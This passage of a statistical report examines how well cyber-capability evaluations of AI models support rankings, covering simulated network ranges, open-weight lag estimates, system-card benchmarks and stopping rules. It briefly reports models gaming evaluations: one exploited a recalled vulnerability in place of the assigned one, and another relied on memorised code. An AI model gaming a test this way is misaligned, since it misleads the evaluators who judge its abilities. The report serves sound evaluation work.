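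All of these probabilities concern one network, The Last Ones. Six completions in ten attempts give a Wilson interval of 31% to 83% for that network, and more attempts on it by UK AISI would not make the interval apply to other networks.

### Why average steps are more informative

Counting only completions ignores most of what a model does in a range. GLM-5.2 has no completions and Kimi K3 has one, which is too small a difference to rank them. But CAISI also reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading US models step 28.5.

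The gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders is 11.5 steps. The standard deviation can be at most 16 steps for a model that averages 17 steps out of 32, and at most 10 for one that averages 28.5. It reaches these maximums only if every run completes either no steps or all 32. With ten runs per model, even this worst case gives the gap a standard error of 6 steps, so the gap is 1.9 standard errors. Most real runs stall partway, so the true standard error is much smaller. The step counts therefore support "significantly below" better than the completions do.

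Kimi K3's lead of six steps over GLM-5.2 is less certain. It is significant if each model's runs have a standard deviation below about 6.5 steps. UK AISI's charts show a band from the worst run to the best, which for ten runs covers about three standard deviations, so a band of 20 steps would put the lead at the borderline of significance.

Steps are also an imperfect unit. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) points out that later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Steps also come in a fixed order, so if all ten runs get stuck at the same obstacle, the average mostly reflects that one obstacle. UK AISI describes a similar pattern for GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

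### A harder range that two models always solve

In December 2026, UK AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted attack path. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (an infrastructure fault ended another), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

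The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's exact test comparing 11 of 11 with 0 of 3 would give a p-value of about 0.005.

The two Astra models, however, can't be ranked by completions, because both true success rates could be anywhere above about 75%. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart the company's most capable models for cybersecurity tasks. On Zero Energy, the support for that claim comes from the cost and length of successful runs. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

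The main doubt about the result comes from the setup of the test range, which confidence intervals don't account for. A fault in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no human defenders, and UK AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features. The comparison between models still holds if all three had the same advantage. The claim that a model can break into a hardened network from outside has weaker support, and UK AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately.

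### From scores to months

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. It gets this figure by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, a lag of 4.3 months by Clark's count (2026, *Import AI 465*). On The Last Ones, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was then almost 7 months old. The range "4 to 7 months" therefore reflects the difference between two kinds of test. It is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't account for chance variation in the scores.

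Kimi K3 shows how much that variation matters. Its average of 17 steps is just above Opus 4.6's 16, and Opus 4.6 was five months older. The Decoder accordingly says that Kimi K3 fits the pattern. Now suppose that its runs have a standard deviation of 6.5 steps. Its true average could then be anywhere from 13 to 21:

| Kimi K3's true average | Closed models on either side | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 13 steps | Opus 4.5 (about 11, November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (16, February 2026) | About 7 months |
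| 17 steps | Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview (22, April 2026) | About 5 months |
| 21 steps | The same two | About 3 months |

The closed models' averages also come from about ten runs each, so the real uncertainty is larger. In general, the error in a lag, measured in months, is the error in the score divided by the frontier's gain per month. The lag is therefore harder to measure when the frontier improves slowly, and almost impossible to measure when the frontier is flat.

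The choice of comparator also affects the estimated lag, because there are only a few closed models to choose from. UK AISI matches DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which gives a lag of 5 months. From the same results, Clark places the model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out three months before Opus 4.5, so the lag is between 5 and 8 months.

On The Last Ones, a cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model 7 months older that wasn't at the frontier. Its lag there must be more than 7 months, which is outside the headline estimate of 4 to 7 months. UK AISI reasonably gives cyber ranges less weight because it has so few of them, but the estimate's upper end of 7 months also comes from a cyber range.

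UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of task difficulty. The evidence for this is good at the three lower levels, which have 18 to 25 tasks each. It is weaker at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, because the average moves by 12.5 points if a single task switches from always failed to always solved.

UK AISI also says that the gap has narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on only two models. A lag of several months is well supported, and it is plausibly shrinking, but confirming that would take a few more open models. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since put the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

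### How fast the length of hacking tasks doubles

UK AISI also estimates how quickly the 80% time horizon is doubling. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

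With two models, the calculation is

doubling time = months between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon grows about ninefold in 15 months. If the later model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time could be as short as 3.6 months (if the horizon is twice the estimate) or as long as 6.8 months (if it is half). The interval is asymmetric because the horizon is in the denominator of the doubling-time formula.

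UK AISI fits a curve through more than two models, which averages out some of this error. It gives 95% bands for each model's horizon but not for the doubling time. Instead, it reports that the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it leaves out any one model. This shows that the trend doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but it can't detect an error that the models share, so the range is probably narrower than a 95% interval would be.

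Errors in the human task times affect the horizon estimates for all models. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. If every time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But if only the long tasks had inflated times, the newest models' horizons would be overstated the most and progress would look faster than it was.

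Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take eight hours or more on every attempt. By the exact method, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length. Lifting the lower limit above 80% would require 17 such tasks, all solved. UK AISI's curve also uses the shorter tasks, so its estimate has some basis, but the results don't set an upper limit on the horizon because the suite has no tasks long enough to make the model fail.

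It is safe to conclude that growth is rapid. UK AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software tasks of METR, a research group that measures the same kind of horizon. The acceleration from 8 to 4.7 months is less certain, because the earlier estimate was based on even fewer models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, and UK AISI says it's unclear whether they mark a new trend.

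Horizons could also be used to estimate the open-weight lag, but the estimate would be just as uncertain. If one model's horizon is off by a factor of two, the estimated lag is off by one doubling time. At 4.7 months, that error is larger than the lower end of UK AISI's range for the lag.

### What a developer's system card reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, drops the company's internal CTF set because its models had saturated it. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats* (2025) reports one of the best-known claims of progress from that set, a jump from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within about three months. That 49-point gap would be statistically significant on any set of more than about 20 tasks.

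The new card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other benchmarks, several of which use real vulnerabilities. These are the ones for which scores are available in figures:

| Evaluation | Tasks | Attempts per task | Interval in the text | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | 5, combined | None | 100% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 262 | 4, best one counts | None | 99.2% | 68.7% |
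| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Not stated | None | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | Not stated | None | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 | Not stated | None | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |

(The ExploitBench scores come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* (2026).) The same OpenAI card does give 95% intervals for tests of whether users can trick the model into giving harmful help.

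The FrontierCyber results support a claim of improvement. Irregular built the benchmark from real phones, databases and online services, without planting any flaws (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Astra solved 38% of the challenges and Sol 15%, a gap of 23 points with an unpaired interval of about plus or minus 8. Even if the two models had solved no challenge in common, Astra alone would have solved 86 and Sol alone 34, a split that would occur by chance only a few times in a million. Challenges that share a target are related, but the design effect would have to be nearly 6 for the gap to lose significance.

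The CyScenarioBench counts don't support the same conclusion. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once and Sol solved six, so the challenges that only one model solved split 3–0 or 4–1 in Astra's favor, which gives a p-value of 0.25 or 0.38. OpenAI also reports average success rates, 59% for Astra and 32 points lower for Sol. That gap would be statistically significant if the per-challenge differences had a standard deviation below about 45 points, which is likely, so the improvement is probably real.

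SRE-Bench's 262 programs are variants of only 19 originals, so results on variants of the same original may be correlated, as with Qiu's mathematics templates. If ρ is also 0.74 here, the 262 programs are equivalent to about 25 independent tasks. Astra's 30-point lead would still be about three standard errors, so this claim holds too.

OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, so it ran its own code using a different one that it recalled from 2024. Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in a flaw-finding test.

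Publishers also score ExploitBench differently. OpenAI counts a stage as reached if the model reaches it in any of five attempts, while Lee and Brumley use three attempts. A model that reaches a stage in 30% of its runs would get credit for it 83% of the time under OpenAI's rule and 66% under Lee and Brumley's. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 869 tasks, while Lee and Brumley list 898.

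The gap between two models can also depend on the turn limit. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, two of the company's models score closer together on ExploitBench with a limit of 600 turns than with a limit of 300.

Score gaps between different developers' models are usually smaller than those between one developer's successive models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* bases its headline on CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. The gap is 1.8 points, with an unpaired interval of plus or minus 2.6 if both models attempted all 1,507 tasks once. A paired comparison would make the gap significant only if the models' results differed on fewer than about 13% of tasks. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 3.8-point lead over the ordinary GPT-5.5 is significant even without pairing, so OpenAI can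 claim to have improved its own model. Task-by-task results are needed to support the claim that it overtook Anthropic's, and a two-point difference between the harnesses would be enough to account for the whole lead.

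## How to plan and report an evaluation that can support a ranking

Before running anything, an evaluator should write down the sentence they will put in the report if the result is clear. It should specify the tasks, the token budget and the direction of the comparison, as in "With 10 million tokens per run, model A solves more intermediate and expert CTF tasks than model B." A sentence like "Model A is better at hacking than model B" is too vague to test.

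*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, similarly advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, and only then pick a benchmark. They should also check that the benchmark still separates strong models.

The evaluator then chooses the smallest gap in pass rates that would change a decision, such as who gets access to a model. This gap and the budget determine whether the evaluation is worth running.

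### Forty tasks ten times, or 200 tasks twice

Suppose the evaluator can afford 400 runs for each of two models. Each model has the variances of the earlier 40-task example (0.14 between tasks and 0.10 within them), and the true gap between the models has a variance of 0.10 across tasks. If the tasks are independent, the earlier variance and power formulas give these results:

| Layout | 95% half-width for one model, tasks in general | Smallest gap the test can reliably detect | Chance of at least one success on a task the model solves 20% of the time |
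|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 12.0 points | 15 points | 89% |
| 200 tasks, 2 runs each | 6.0 | 9 | 36% |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 4.8 | 8 | 20% |

If a 10-point gap matters, 200 tasks with two runs each can detect it, but 40 tasks with ten runs each can't. A single run of 400 tasks is slightly better, but it can't be used to estimate how much results vary between runs. If a 5-point gap matters, none of these layouts is enough. The evaluator would need about 630 tasks with two runs each, and should otherwise make a weaker claim.

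Running each of 40 tasks ten times suits questions about those tasks, such as whether a new installation of a benchmark works properly. Abbas and colleagues investigate any score that differs from the published one by more than 5%. Two identical installations would differ by more than 5 percentage points about half the time with one run per task, but about one time in 40 with ten runs per task. Ten runs are also better for finding tasks that a model solves only occasionally.

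Abbas and colleagues choose the number of runs by having a model attempt 100 random questions ten times each in a pilot, then applying Miller's rule for when to stop adding runs. That pilot takes 1,000 runs, more than the whole budget here. For a ranking, the evaluator would usually do better to use those runs on new tasks.

New tasks may cost money to build, however. For a fixed total cost, the most precise comparison uses approximately this many runs per task:

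K = √( (cost of a new task / cost of one run by each model) × (within-task variance / between-task variance) )

For a paired comparison, the within-task variance is the sum of the two models' within-task variances, here 0.20, and the between-task variance is the variance of the true gap between them, here 0.10. If a new task costs $1,000 to build and check, and one run by each model costs $20 in total, K is √(50 × 2), or 10 runs per task. If the tasks already exist, their cost is close to zero, and the evaluator should run each one only once or twice.

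The evaluator should take tasks from several competitions, for the reasons given earlier, and record each task's difficulty so that they can weight the results by it. Qiu found that scores on random 40-task samples from SWE-bench had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Weighting each level of difficulty by its share of the full benchmark reduced this to about 5.5 points. Without weighting, a random sample would need about 67 tasks to be as precise.

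### Settings and analysis fixed before the first run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and other settings may differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Abbas and colleagues use untuned responses for consistency, and accept that this may favour some models. Equal tuning effort seems fairer than identical prompts for ranking models by what attackers could achieve with them. The evaluator could try the same number of prompts for each model on separate practice tasks, and record every change and its effect.

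The evaluator should also write a dated analysis plan before seeing any results. The plan should name the pairs of models to compare, the statistical test, any equivalence margin, the correction for multiple comparisons, and the rule for excluding faulty runs. Someone who makes these choices afterwards can try several analyses and keep the one that gives a significant gap, even without intending to mislead.

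### Why stopping at a significant gap produces false findings

Suppose two equally good models attempt 200 tasks in five batches of 40. After each batch, the evaluator tests the gap in pass rates at the 5% level and stops if it is significant. Each test alone has a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance that at least one of the five is significant is about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

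This happens because the evaluation stops after a lucky lead, before later tasks can cancel it, but continues after an unlucky start. An evaluator who could keep adding tasks forever would eventually find a "significant" gap between any two equal models.

Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter threshold at every look. With five looks, raising the threshold for the gap from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the overall false-finding rate back to 5%. To keep the same power, the evaluator may need to run up to about 23% more tasks, but a large gap can end the evaluation early.

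Arviv and colleagues mention O'Brien and Fleming's method as an alternative. Its threshold is very strict at the first looks and close to the ordinary one at the last. The method is probably the better choice for CTF tasks, because the bell-curve approximation is least reliable for an early batch of 40.

Both methods require the evaluator to schedule the looks in advance. They also treat the observations as independent, so each batch should contain new tasks in random order. Repeating the same 40 tasks doesn't provide independent observations for a claim about hacking tasks in general.

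The evaluator can stop testing when there is a clear winner. Arviv and colleagues also describe rules for stopping when two models are equivalent within a margin, when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or when a score is precise enough.

A test of these rules used existing results from 206 models that process images and text, on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. For pairs of models more than 2 points apart, the sequential test usually used at least 60% fewer examples. About a quarter of the pairs were too close to separate even with the full set.

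A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test. But the sequential test could use up to 12 times as many examples on close pairs, so its advantage came partly from extra data. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs, which a leaderboard would need to do.

Stopping early would save less on CTF tasks, because the smallest starting sample in that study was 600 examples, more than most CTF benchmarks contain. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gap between models. If two models disagree on 30% of tasks, Pocock's threshold for stopping after the first 40 tasks is a lead of about 21 points. An evaluator who stops there when the true gap is 10 points will report at least twice the true gap. The report should therefore state the stopping rule and, if the budget allows, include a second measurement on new tasks.

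### How optstop decides when to stop

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a free UK AISI tool that works with the Inspect framework. It stops when a model's score is precise enough, not when one model appears to be ahead of another, so it doesn't favour lucky leads in the way described above. For pass-or-fail tasks, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator divides the evaluation into groups, typically one model on one benchmark, and sets a target width for the intervals. The order of the tasks should be random, which is not Inspect's default.
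2. As runs finish, optstop updates a credible interval (a Bayesian interval) for the model's success rate on each task. When the interval for a task is narrow enough, optstop schedules no more runs of that task.
3. At regular points, it fits a hierarchical model to all the tasks in a group and calculates an interval for the average success rate. If this interval is narrower than its own target, the whole group stops. A target width of 5 points means plus or minus 2.5, by default at 97% credibility.
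4. If an interval is still too wide, optstop checks whether it has stabilised. It fits a line to the recent widths and stops if the line is nearly flat and not becoming steeper.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and requires the line to be five times flatter. This gives rare successes more time to appear.
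6. If no rule applies, the evaluation uses its full budget.

Pilditch tested optstop on public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, none of which were CTF sets. The tests covered nine settings, nearly all with 200 tasks and ten runs per task. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and the average score changed by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale.

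With pass-or-fail scoring, the most relevant case for CTF tasks, the savings were 59% to 84%. They fell to about half in a leaner test with 100 tasks and five runs each, and could fall further on a CTF benchmark. In the 40-task example, the 97% interval for those tasks is still about 7 points wide after all 400 runs, so the evaluation would never reach a 5-point target and stop early.

With a 10-point target, optstop would stop after roughly 190 runs. The 95% half-width for hacking tasks in general would then be 12.4 points instead of 12.0, so the last 210 runs would add almost nothing to a ranking. The interval would still be far too wide to separate close models, because optstop can't add tasks. The evaluator could use the saved runs on 105 new tasks, if that many exist.

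In Pilditch's simulations, optstop's nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch mainly attributes this to small samples, but the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy probably explains most of it. Optstop computes an interval for the average over the tasks in the group, but in the simulation this interval was compared with the rate for the population the tasks were drawn from. With the variances in that simulation, a correct 94% interval for benchmark accuracy would contain the population rate about 82% of the time. An evaluator who wants to rank models on hacking in general should therefore use optstop to save runs and calculate the wider interval for generalized accuracy separately.

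The extra caution for rare successes never applied in the nine main tests, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Adding the caution increased the number of runs before optstop stopped from 120 to 910 and lowered the estimated success rate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

However, that test applied the caution to estimates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. The estimate was 2.7%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop. Evaluators should consider a higher threshold for dangerous abilities.

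UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests introducing optstop gradually. An evaluator can first apply it to finished evaluations, then use a "shadow mode" that completes every run and records where optstop would have stopped, and only then let it stop runs. Shadow mode would be a good way to test optstop on CTF tasks.

### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to disclose

The US government's main guidance on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document on automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In July 2026, the international network's guide still referred readers to the initial draft for tests of AI agents, which the guide itself doesn't cover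 in depth.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft's recommendations include that evaluators document their settings, consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft's statistical guidance distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format or the test environment. These points cover most of what a reader needs to check a ranking. Item-level results are the essential part, but the draft only asks evaluators to consider publishing them.

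The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They use five runs per task because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. That is a good reason to repeat runs when measuring reliability. But for a ranking with 400 runs per model, running 80 tasks five times each instead of 400 tasks once would raise the smallest detectable gap from 8 points to about 12.

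### What to report

A report that ranks models should include at least the following:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The number of tasks, their sources and how the evaluator chose them | Related tasks count for less than independent ones, and the selection limits what the score represents |
| The number of runs per task, and each model's successes on each task | Others can recompute the intervals and compare the models task by task |
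| The interval method and its level | An error bar could be a 90%, 95% or 97% interval, or only the range from worst run to best |
| The target quantity (these tasks, or tasks like them) | In the 40-task example with ten runs each, the half-width is 3.1 points for one and 12.0 for the other |
| The paired difference, its interval and any margin set in advance | Separate error bars don't settle whether one model is ahead |
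| The token, turn or dollar budget, the harness and the amount of tuning | Any of these can change a score by more than the interval's width |
| Excluded runs, refusals, server faults and the stopping rule, for each model | Unequal exclusions or an unplanned stop can create a lead |

Suppose A solves 64.0% of 200 tasks and B solves 58.5%, with two runs per task and the variances used above. The evaluator could write: "A's lead is 5.5 points, with a paired 95% interval of −0.7 to 11.7 for tasks of this kind." The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that A is better. If the evaluator had set a margin of 5 points in advance, the data would support the claim that A is not worse than B by that much.

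### Expensive runs and private tasks

Long runs may cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI. On Zero Energy, the hardened test network in the previous section, the median successful run cost $168 for one model and $429 for another. At those prices, 400 runs would cost about $67,000 for the first model and $172,000 for the second.

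In such cases, the evaluator should cut repeated runs before cutting tasks. Abbas and colleagues allow contributors who are checking new software to use only 10% to 20% of a benchmark, or to spend at most $100. That may be enough to find faults, but 10% to 20% of a 40-task benchmark is only four to eight tasks. With one run per task and fewer than six tasks, no difference can be significant on the exact test. A small evaluation can still establish a very large gap, such as when one model succeeds in every run and the other in none. If it can't separate two models, the report should leave them unranked.

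An evaluator can publish results for each task without publishing the tasks themselves. Publishing the tasks would spoil them for future tests, so the international network recommends keeping questions or answers private. The results can go in a table with a code for each task, a code for its source, its difficulty and each model's number of successes. If each model had one run per task, four totals are enough for McNemar's test: the number of tasks both models solved, only A solved, only B solved, and neither solved.

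Transcripts are harder to share because they can contain solutions, but an outside reviewer could read them confidentially. Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to give outsiders access to private tests, and call for a trusted system for doing so. Without one, readers of a private evaluation can't check whether the tasks worked, although they can check the arithmetic.

### Safety decisions that cannot wait for significance

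A developer or government may have to decide on safeguards before anyone can collect enough data to rank the models. Such a decision often doesn't need a ranking, and may depend only on whether a model's ability could be above a threshold.

Suppose a developer's rule requires extra safeguards unless the evidence rules out a pass rate of 20% or more on a set of dangerous tasks. A model solves 4 of 40 tasks, or 10%. The Wilson interval is 4% to 23%, so a rate of 20% or more is still plausible and the safeguards are required. If the model had solved two tasks, the interval would end at 16.5% and the safeguards would not be required. In both cases, the developer can decide immediately using the upper end of the interval.

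Under this rule, poor data lead to more caution, so a developer who thinks the safeguards are unnecessary has a reason to pay for more tasks. However, some harmless models will face restrictions, and somebody has to decide where to set the threshold.

The upper end of a pass rate's confidence interval can't be used to rank models. Suppose model X solves 4 of 40 tasks and model Y solves 40 of 400 similar ones. Both have a pass rate of 10%, but X's interval ends at 23% and Y's at 13%. Ordering the models by upper end would put X first only because it attempted fewer tasks. Ranking X above Y requires an interval for the difference between their pass rates, and here that interval would contain zero.

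Some safety rules depend on a comparison, such as the EU code's exemption for models no riskier than a reference model. To apply these rules, the developer needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two models' pass rates and a margin set in advance, as described earlier.

Evaluators can also use sequential tests to decide whether a model's score is above or below a threshold. Arviv and colleagues stopped testing a model once its score was clearly below 60 points, and stopped testing the others once their scores were precise enough. This took 30% of the full set of examples, compared with 50% with the precision rule alone. A safety evaluator could likewise stop once the whole confidence interval is on one side of the threshold, provided the interval is adjusted for repeated looks at the data.

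Even the upper end of the confidence interval covers only random error, so a developer who uses it to justify going without safeguards needs runs with a generous budget and no refusals.
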